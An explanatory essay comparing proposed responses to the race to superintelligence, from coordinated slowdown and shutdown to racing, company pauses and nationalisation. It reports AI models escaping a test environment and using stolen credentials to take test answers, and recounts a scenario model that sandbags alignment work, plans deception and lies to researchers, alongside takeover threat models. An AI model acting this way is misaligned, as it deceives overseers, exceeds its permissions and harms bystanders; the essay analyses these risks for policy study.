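# Plan A versus Plan S: a negotiated, verified slowdown or a shutdown in answer to the race to superintelligence

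## The race to superintelligence and the plans proposed for it

Plan A and Plan S are two proposals for how governments should respond to the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. Under Plan A, the United States, China and eventually other countries would agree to develop AI slowly and openly, each able to check on the others, and would build superintelligence only once they judged it safe. Under Plan S, they would stop developing more capable AI for years or decades. Both names come from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a book-length scenario published in July 2026, which favours Plan A.

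### Superintelligence and how it might arrive

Nobody has built a superintelligence, but the leading AI companies say openly that they want to build AI that can do anything a person can. In *The Problem*, an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. They point to the board game Go, where, within about a year, programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

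The AI Futures Project uses the term "top-expert-dominating AI", or top-expert-level AI, for AI just short of superintelligence. It matches or beats the best people at almost everything, but by a small enough margin that people still have some hope of supervising it. It would be like an enormous staff of first-rate experts who work fast and cost little. The difference between this and superintelligence is one of degree, but the boundary matters because Plan A includes a long pause before AI crosses it.

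All AI needs compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run it, or the amount of calculation they supply. Training produces a model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who steals the weights has the model. More compute generally produces a more capable model. Compute is also the part of AI that governments can most easily find. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that only a few factories in the world can make the chips and that most of the chips are in data centres the size of small cities.

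METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the figures and added much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update showed recent models finishing tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. These are largely software tasks with answers that can be checked. Models do worse where work calls for judgment. METR's staff had AI design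 evaluations for them and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no leading model met the standard that the research group Epoch AI expects of its own employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI recorded on work inside the company. The trend is real, but a week-long horizon on benchmark tasks is a poor guide to how much of a person's job a model could take over.

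These figures worry people because AI research is largely software work. An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins once AI does the research that improves AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort and so produces a still more capable model. Progress speeds up, even with no new chips, if each round returns more than the one before, and slows if it returns less. The link from labour to total effort is the doubtful one, because researchers test their ideas by running experiments, and even more capable researchers have to wait for computers to run them on.

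METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some evidence on the loop. METR estimated that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was improving its models about twice as fast as it had in the past, though the evaluators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

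For AI progress to double in speed, researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double; since the measurement is rough, she uses a range of 2 to 3. Better methods in turn take both labour and compute for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that progress on methods is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. Then labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when everyone works faster, which raises her estimate of today's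 increase in labour to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, say about 12. Her model is deliberately crude, and a different weight on compute would change the answer a good deal, but the direction seems right.

Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would block any speed-up. A shortage could still limit progress later, and he still calls an intelligence explosion far from inevitable. The AI Futures Project is more concerned. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

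### Why rivals go faster than they want to

A fast transition would matter less if developers knew how to control the AI systems it produced. Alignment is the work of making an AI reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and nobody has a method they can show will work on a system much smarter than its makers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, gave one reason in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He argued that an intelligent system with the wrong aims may understand its position and hide those aims until it no longer has to, in which case testing would miss the most important fault. Bensinger and colleagues go further and expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's.

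Companies and governments may believe all of this and hurry anyway, because each has a rival. Two states may both prefer a slow pace to a race. But each reasons that slowing down alone would give a racing rival a decisive advantage, and nobody outside a state's data centres can tell whether it has slowed down. So both race, although neither wanted to. In the AI 2040 scenario, as Astral Codex Ten summarises it, the US government gets stuck at this point. It can see that it is losing control of events, but analysts insist that China would continue its research if America stopped.

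How hard the trap is to escape depends on what drives it. If only fear drives it, reliable inspection should help a lot, since each side could see the other slow down and would lose its reason to race. If one side would rather win than draw, an agreement also has to make cheating look hopeless or winning look unattractive. Kokotajlo thinks AI itself makes winning somewhat less attractive. A nuclear arsenal poses little danger to the country that owns it, but he thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. A superintelligence that did obey could let a president or a chief executive seize power at home. A government that accepted this would see much less to gain from coming first, but many people in government don't accept it.

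The United States may be racing partly against its own work. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's view that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so a slower America would mean a slower China. Lifland and colleagues add that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights too.

### Where the plan letters come from

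Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out the lettered plans in October 2025. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks them by how much political will each requires and how much time it gains for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and gains about ten years. Under Plan B, only the US government is committed, and it might secure one to three years. Under Plan C, a leading company acts alone and has only its lead over its nearest rival, which Greenblatt put at two to nine months. Under Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with a limited share of the compute and almost no extra time. Plan E covers the case where hardly anyone is trying. Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Even so, he advised people to put most of their effort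 into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

Greenblatt then co-wrote *AI 2040* with Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead. Their organisation was already well known for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which the race ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. Its record as a forecast is mixed but respectable. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, the team calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

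*AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, reused Greenblatt's letters, changed what some of them meant and added Plan S. The right-hand column shows the newer versions, as listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

| Plan | Greenblatt, October 2025 | *AI 2040*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation; about 10 years gained | A deal with China for a coordinated slowdown |
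| B | The US government secures time for safety work; 1 to 3 years | Sabotage of rival projects, China's above all, to gain time |
| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety; 2 to 9 months | "Burn the lead": much the same idea |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support; almost no time | A race to superintelligence |
| E | Hardly any dedicated effort; no time | No such plan |
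| S | No such plan | A shutdown of further AI development |

Plan B is the easiest label to misread. Greenblatt uses it for a level of commitment, that of a government willing to find a year or more for safety, while *AI 2040* uses it for a particular, hostile way of finding that time. Greenblatt also asked what people worried about AI should do given the existing political will, whereas *AI 2040* has an American government choosing among the plans in 2029, after an election dominated by AI. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, has since used the letters more loosely, grouping A and S under "Plan A", as attempts at a global pause, and most of the rest under "Plan C". This grouping suits his question of whether people should prepare for a pause or for its failure, but it hides the disagreement between those who would use a pause to proceed slowly and those who would stop. Neither Greenblatt's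 plans nor those in *AI 2040* include nationalisation, an omission that one reader raised in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement.

*AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Kokotajlo told the news site Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. The text does include forecasts, though. Alexander says the authors let America make only good decisions, then tried to predict how everyone else would behave, including countries with reason to thwart it. Richard Ngo, a researcher who commented on drafts, complained that this makes it hard to tell which parts are goals and which are there for realism, and thezvi found that many other readers had the same trouble.

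The year in the title, 2040, is when superintelligence arrives in the recommended scenario, in which the United States and China agree to hold it off. Without a deal, it arrives in 2030. That earlier date may no longer match the authors' own views, since in November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that top-expert-level AI would arrive before 2028. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin, because he doubts that superintelligence would have anything close to the powers its authors imagine. Mowshowitz disagrees with such critics but grants that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A. The same surely applies to Plan S, which would require people to give up more.

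For those who do expect superintelligence, Plans B, C and D let the race continue, with one side trying to hold back its rivals, use its lead well or just win. Plans A and S would end the race by agreement, and both would need governments to be able to see into one another's data centres. They differ on whether states that can restrain the race should keep developing AI slowly or stop. *AI 2040* expresses some sympathy for a shutdown but expects it to be unstable and hard to win support for. Nate Soares of MIRI puts more hope in a halt, because he doubts that people working with AIs on alignment would arrive at the right answers.

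## Racing ahead and spending a lead on safety

Plan D is the race itself, in which each company builds more capable AI as fast as it can and does whatever safety work fits around that. It is what happens if governments and companies choose nothing else. Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, calls it the path America was on before Anthropic's Mythos model and is mostly still on. The US government did respond to the new models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another. These measures determined who could use a finished model but did not stop anyone from building the next one.

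Under Plan C, the front runner races until its AI is close to superintelligence, or until something alarming happens, and then stops making it more capable. It spends its lead, the time it is ahead of its nearest rival, on safety, and resumes the race when the lead is nearly gone. The stop can't come much earlier, because the company has to race to get a lead and because the faults it most needs to study may appear only in very capable systems. The stop also can't last much longer than the lead. An outsider therefore could not tell Plan C from Plan D for most of the race.

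### The case for racing

Many people would carry on because they see no reason to slow down. If superintelligence is decades away, or would be less powerful than predicted, a slowdown gives up growth and useful inventions without preventing any harm. Timothy B. Lee objects less to the predicted dates than to the idea that superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. The writer Ramez Naam says evidence of a fast takeoff and a real risk of losing control would change his mind, but he thinks steeply diminishing returns make an explosion from software alone improbable. thezvi collects both reactions.

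The evidence on dates has moved against them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview recorded before *AI 2040* was published, Lifland put his median date for top-expert-level AI at about 2035. By November he and his colleagues thought it about as likely as not to arrive before 2028. A forecast that changes so much in a year deserves some suspicion, though this one moved toward an earlier, more alarming date. Lee's doubt is harder to test, but the case for slowing down requires only that an AI could outwit the people guarding it, not that it be omnipotent.

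Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, can't tell which camp is right and has suggested that both sides agree now on a list of events, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make a slowdown acceptable. Sceptics could sign because they expect none of the events to happen. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour the deal, since people have already ignored several supposed red lines. The slowdown could also come too late. Kokotajlo complained to Rodriguez and Cox that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much safer to automate those jobs last. If they are, an intelligence explosion could be well under way before unemployment reached 25%.

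Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, trusts the market to deal with alignment. He argues that companies have a reason to make AI controllable because customers want AI that does what they ask, and he points out that safety has improved along with capability. He also asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Mythos safe. This is a good question, because researchers can't study the faults of a system that doesn't exist yet. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, replied that its plan would let AI develop quickly to top-expert level and pause only then.

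The market argument works less well for the faults that matter most here. Buyers pay to remove faults they notice, and an AI that hid its aims, as Kokotajlo fears, would look like an excellent product until it no longer needed to hide them. Buyers also have little reason to pay for preventing harm to other people. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment. According to Nolan, they then used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test they had been given. Hugging Face was a bystander, and no customer was using the models at the time. The systems that might drive an intelligence explosion would also work mainly inside the company that made them, so the only buyer would be the developer itself, which would be in a hurry.

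Racing would also bring the benefits sooner. People are dying now of diseases that better AI might cure, and some of them would die because of a slowdown. How many depends on what slows down. The think tank IFP argues that a "paced" form of automated AI research might still improve AI much faster than today, and that spreading existing AI more widely would have huge value. Kokotajlo thinks that even AI frozen at today's level would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did. The loss from delay has to be weighed against the chance of losing everything in an AI takeover. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk differ by 68 percentage points between Plan A and Plan E, and someone who believed in even a quarter of that difference would need to value speed very highly to prefer the race.

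### Racing against a rival state

In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous can accept this argument if they believe that somebody will build it and that coming second would be worse than the danger.

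In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises of the argument for racing but draw the opposite conclusion. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, that states know this, and that they put their own survival first. To be decisive, the advantage would have to include the power to defeat a nuclear deterrent. A rival that saw America approaching that power would therefore see a threat to its existence and have strong reason to act before the project was finished. It could steal the research, which would shrink the American lead. If American security were too good for that, the rival might attack data centres or chip factories, gambling that a limited strike would not escalate.

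Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which America might avoid an attack by its rival. The rival might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. America might hide its progress, but that would be hard for a project that needed so many chips and researchers and so much electricity. Or the rival might hold back because it still expected to win, but then the race would have to be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

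They cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence about real governments, because players in a war game risk nothing. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war.

If America finishes first without a war, it must then control an AI stronger than any army, since a decisive advantage requires one that strong. Losing control would be as bad as losing a war, and it would be more likely than if progress were slower. An advantage is decisive only if AI improves too fast for rivals to respond, which leaves very little time to check whether the old methods of control still work. Even if the government kept control of the AI, a coup at home could end American democracy.

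A government could accept all this and race anyway, as an example from Katzke and Futerman shows. Suppose American leaders believe they have a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, and see a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider that outcome as bad as losing control themselves, they will race, accepting a 10% chance of killing everyone because holding back seems twice as risky. But Kokotajlo would put the chance of losing control above 50%, and even at 50%, racing makes sense only if China is more than 50% likely to go ahead. Bessent in effect puts the chance that China will go ahead near 100%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether anything could persuade China to stop.

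Katzke and Futerman think the race could be stopped, because they see it as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each state does best by matching the other's choice, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would do better by racing regardless. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back earns 10*p* points on average, and racing earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, so fairly modest inspections might be enough to end the race.

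This result depends mostly on the 2, the low value Katzke and Futerman give to winning the race. If that value were 9, a state would have to be more than half sure that its rival would hold back before it did so itself. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and trust no longer helps. An official who expects an American superintelligence to be obedient and benign would put the value above 10. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. The conclusions of any such model depend a good deal on what the modeller thinks the winner gets.

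*The Manhattan Trap* is most persuasive against people who expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage and who see racing as the safe choice. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually, with rivals keeping up, can reject the argument, but on that view coming first matters much less and there is no special reason to race to superintelligence.

### Plan C from warning to restart

Some of the people running the race say they want to be able to slow it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 staff at the leading companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly do so alone. Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as writing that the company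 does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. It also quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, as saying that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

Plan C is the slowdown a company could try on its own. The alternative "slowdown ending" of *AI 2027* shows how it might go. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has largely automated its research with a model called Agent-4 and is two months ahead of DeepCent, its Chinese rival.

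Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as though it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover, though none of this evidence is proof. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down. In the other ending, the same committee has the same evidence but votes 6–4 to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs go away, and the AIs eventually kill almost everyone. According to a footnote, scheming like Agent-4's could very plausibly go uncaught, in which case Plan C would never reach its pause.

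After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. The alignment team questions isolated copies about their earlier research and catches them in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to older models.

OpenBrain next moves people and computing power to safety. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times the expertise it had before, and trains a new model, Safer-1, that has to reason in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, while Agent-4 could speed it up 70-fold. OpenBrain therefore loses time twice, first while it stands still and then because it moves on more slowly. Kokotajlo calls the second loss a "safety tax", and he suspects that nobody could build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.

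By December, two months after the vote, DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain. If OpenBrain were on its own, Plan C would end here, and the company would have to race on with whatever it had learned. The scenario avoids this by having the President merge the five trailing American companies into the project, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50% and slowly restores the lead. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, about six months after the vote. By then AIs have written most of the case for its safety, and the researchers can't agree whether to believe it.

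AI 2027 does not recommend this course, and one of its appendices is titled "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation". Lifland told AXRP that the people in that ending "barely got by". He also said the team had tried for some time to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic. That failure is stronger evidence against Plan C than the happy ending is for it. Kokotajlo now thinks a few months would probably not be enough. Developers might have to stop and restart several times on the way to superintelligence, and he expects the whole job to take more than a year.

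OpenAI came closest to spending a lead on safety after its models broke into Hugging Face. It shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved and paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios. Several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed the line at which OpenAI had pledged to stop development until it had better controls. Whatever the pause covered, OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September, amid talk of a "generational leap". A few days later, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer.

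### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest American rival and twelve months ahead of China. If it stops while the others carry on at their old pace, the American rival will catch up in six months. China will still be six months behind, but the company can't use that remaining lead unless somebody restrains its American competitors.

The safety tax shortens the stop further. Suppose a company with a six-month lead stops when it is six months of full-speed work from superintelligence, and its safer method runs at three-quarters of the old speed. The remaining work then takes eight months. The extra two months use up part of the lead, so the company can stop for only four. At half speed, the remaining work takes twelve months and the company can't stop at all without falling behind. In general, if the lead is *L*, the remaining work at full speed takes *D*,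 and the new speed is a fraction *s* of the old, the longest stop is *L* − *D*(1/*s* − 1).

| Situation | Rival that sets the limit | Longest stop, then full speed | Longest stop, then three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company acts alone | American rival, 6 months behind | 6 months | 4 months |
| American rivals stop as well | China, 12 months behind | 12 months | 10 months |
| The company acts alone and China steals its weights | China, now 2 months behind | 2 months | None |

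The last row resembles the plot of *AI 2027*, where China starts about six months behind and closes most of the gap by stealing a model. China therefore limits the pause in the story, though in reality a domestic rival might.

Real leads would not shrink this neatly. If Chinese companies rely heavily on American discoveries, as Kokotajlo believes, they would slow down as they approached the point where the leader had stopped, so its lead would last longer. But the leader would not know exactly how far behind its rivals were, so a cautious board would restart early.

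A long lead also brings back the danger of war. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that still hopes to win has less reason to attack, but Plan C works best when the rival is far behind and has the least hope of winning. In the slowdown ending, China considers war once it fears that the American lead will become insurmountable. Any lead long enough for a company to solve alignment may also be long enough to frighten a nuclear power.

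### How large the leads are now

In their 2025 scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues imagined the other companies three to nine months behind the leader. China, with about 12% of the world's AI compute, would be about six months behind in mid-2026. By early 2026 the race among American companies looked closer. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes several companies "jockeying for the lead" and gives its fictional leader two rivals only one month behind. Lifland thinks the race tightened because OpenAI's early advantage came mostly from a head start in using far more compute than anyone else, and compute did not stay concentrated in one company.

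These are forecasters' assumptions, and outsiders would struggle to replace them with measurements because the companies don't release their best models immediately. In September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Comparing the models on sale can therefore miss months of progress at any company. The companies' executives have much the same difficulty judging their rivals' progress.

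If the lead is about one month, Plan C leaves little time for safety work. The leader could stop for a few weeks but would then have to resume at nearly full speed, which rules out any safety method that slows development substantially. The closest competitors would also be American and subject to American law. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules.

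## Nationalising the labs and sabotaging rivals

A government acting alone, without a treaty, can take control of AI development at home or try to hold it back abroad.

Nationalising the labs determines who builds superintelligence, but not how fast they build it. A state that ran every leading lab could race, pause for a year or bring the labs into a deal with China, so people with very different aims support nationalisation. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work people can. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants to take what he considers a weapon of mass destruction away from oligarchs.

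### From contracts to ownership

Under the loosest form of control, companies keep their labs and the government buys from them, inspects them or licenses their models. The United States has been moving this way without much legislation. An executive order in June 2026 did not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The same month, a directive told agencies to form closer partnerships with AI companies and to guard their models and data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). In September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). By October, Conner was writing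 about a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

A forced merger goes further. The government combines several companies' chips, researchers and model weights into one project and decides what it does, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Under outright ownership, the state buys or seizes the companies themselves.

A state could control a merged project without owning the labs, by staffing it entirely with private contractors, or it could own shares in a lab and have no say over it. In June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund" to which OpenAI would donate shares, and adds that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) calls this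 nationalisation and accuses its supporters of hypocrisy. But a minority stake without a veto would not let officials stop a training run, and it might make them less willing to, since the government would profit from the company's growth.

### What American law allows

The main legal tool is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to mobilise industry for the Korean War. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that, read literally, the act lets the president compel companies to accept contracts that national defence requires, and control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to it. A president could therefore direct so many chips to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the result would be much like nationalisation. Hastings-Woodhouse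 notes that experts dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, a critical history for the libertarian Cato Institute, says administrations of both parties have used the act to subsidise favoured industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, reported that the Biden administration was using it to require AI developers to share the results of safety tests, starting in January 2024. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations but did not specify which tests to run, and the government revoked it a year later. The act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *What to know about Defense Protection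 Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had repeatedly objected to unchecked government use of AI.

Seizing a company is harder than giving it orders. President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. President Wilson had that authority when he took over the railways in the First World War, and the government paid their owners. A president acting alone could probably put a lot of pressure on the labs through contracts and control over chips, but full ownership would almost certainly require Congress's approval and a very large sum in compensation.

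### Security and a longer lead

The best argument for a national project is that private labs can't keep secrets from a determined state. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and constitutional lawyers. They concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. They quote a researcher who said people at one lab joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. If they are right, America's lead is smaller than it looks, because China could copy an almost finished superintelligence, sabotage the original and finish the work itself. China might also know more about a lab's progress than Washington does, since American agencies don't spy on American companies.

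Many of the interviewees are anonymous and the report is partly redacted, so readers have to take much of this on trust. But the general worry has other support. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to stop a well-resourced state from stealing weights without government help. Agencies could provide that help without owning the labs, by vetting staff and guarding privately run data centres.

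A takeover would not make the labs secure quickly, either. Harris and Harris say that key data-centre components come from China and that replacing those suppliers would take years. Many leading researchers are Chinese nationals, and a project might exclude them if its rules were strict or fail to protect them from pressure by Beijing if its rules were lax. If top-expert-level AI arrives as soon as Lifland and his colleagues expect, a project that began today might still be under construction when it most needed to be secure.

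A merger would do more to reduce domestic racing, because only foreign rivals would then limit how long the leader could stop. A single project could also pool chips that several companies now use to repeat similar work. But these changes would let the government go slowly without requiring it to. A president who agreed with Bessent that China won't pause would use the extra chips to go faster.

### Power and secrecy

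Under nationalisation, one chain of command would control the most capable AI in the country. If a president misused it, no competing lab would have a similar system, and if AIs did most of the project's work, there would be few people who could refuse an order. Harris and Harris accept that existing checks and balances were not designed for this. They want safeguards like those in the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. The nuclear chain of command is an odd model for this, because an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent.

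Ackerman complains that private ownership also concentrates power. Adam Thierer takes the opposite side in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the think tank R Street Institute. He argues that every big technological revolution brings calls for central control or public ownership, always on much the same grounds. That is a fair warning about how readily people turn to control, but it doesn't settle the present case, because earlier communications technologies could not escape their owners' control.

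Secrecy makes abuse and error harder to catch. In a classified project, a whistleblower like the one who exposes Agent-4 in *AI 2027* could go to prison for the leak. Even the present, milder system is hard to scrutinise. Conner points out that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies sharing models with other governments.

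Hastings-Woodhouse tries to design a central project that could notice a danger and stop. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and takes no position on whether such a project should exist. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a set list. The amount of growth chosen affects how often models are tested. In 2025 OpenAI's policy required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 16-fold increase, that would mean four rounds of tests at OpenAI, two at Anthropic and one at DeepMind.

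She suggests a separate channel for urgent warnings, modelled on one that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, that channel cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff could object through a representative who kept their names secret, and both engineers and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Before moving to each new stage, the project would need a safety case, which is a structured argument that the next system would not cause a catastrophe.

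Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe. Other teams would plan for crises with rival states, set limits on automated research and develop ways to verify an international agreement, so that the project could stop racing if alignment proved too hard.

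These rules would make a central project much safer than one built around a deadline. But the board would have to refuse a president who believed the country was about to lose the race, and the public might never learn that he had overruled it. Before the project gained momentum, Congress would need to give the board real independence, and some members of Congress would need access to the evidence.

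### How rivals would respond

The other danger is how China would react. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue, much as Katzke and Futerman do, that China would respond if America gathered its chips and best researchers in a desert compound to win permanent dominance. Satellites would find the site easily. China would be in danger if America lost control of its AI, and at America's mercy if it didn't. Hendrycks and his colleagues think such a project would typically end in extreme escalation.

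Private labs with the same goal pose much the same threat as a national project, so merging them might change less than this implies. A rival could find one accountable project easier to negotiate with than several companies. The cause for alarm would be a declared aim of dominance, together with the means to achieve it.

Even a successful project would need a plan for afterwards. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what good it does to reach AGI a year or two before China if China then catches up. The winner could use its lead to stop China, but that might start the war it had hoped to avoid. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan from the beginning for a peaceful outcome that leaves rivals their sovereignty, and admits that this may be impossible.

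### The takeover missing from *AI 2040*

The reader who found nationalisation missing from *AI 2040* argued, in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, that candidates in an election dominated by AI would compete to offer the simplest remedy for an unpopular industry, and that taking over the companies would beat any other proposal. The reader also doubted that a government could make a deal with China while leaving superintelligence in private hands.

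The prediction about elections is plausible. The claim about a deal is weaker, because inspectors already visit privately owned plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government must be able to make its companies obey a deal, but it can do that through licences and inspections. Plan A is also partly the opposite of merging the labs, since the AI Futures Project wants research made public and dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. Still, the scenario assumes that Washington makes only good decisions, so it can leave out a takeover that voters might demand.

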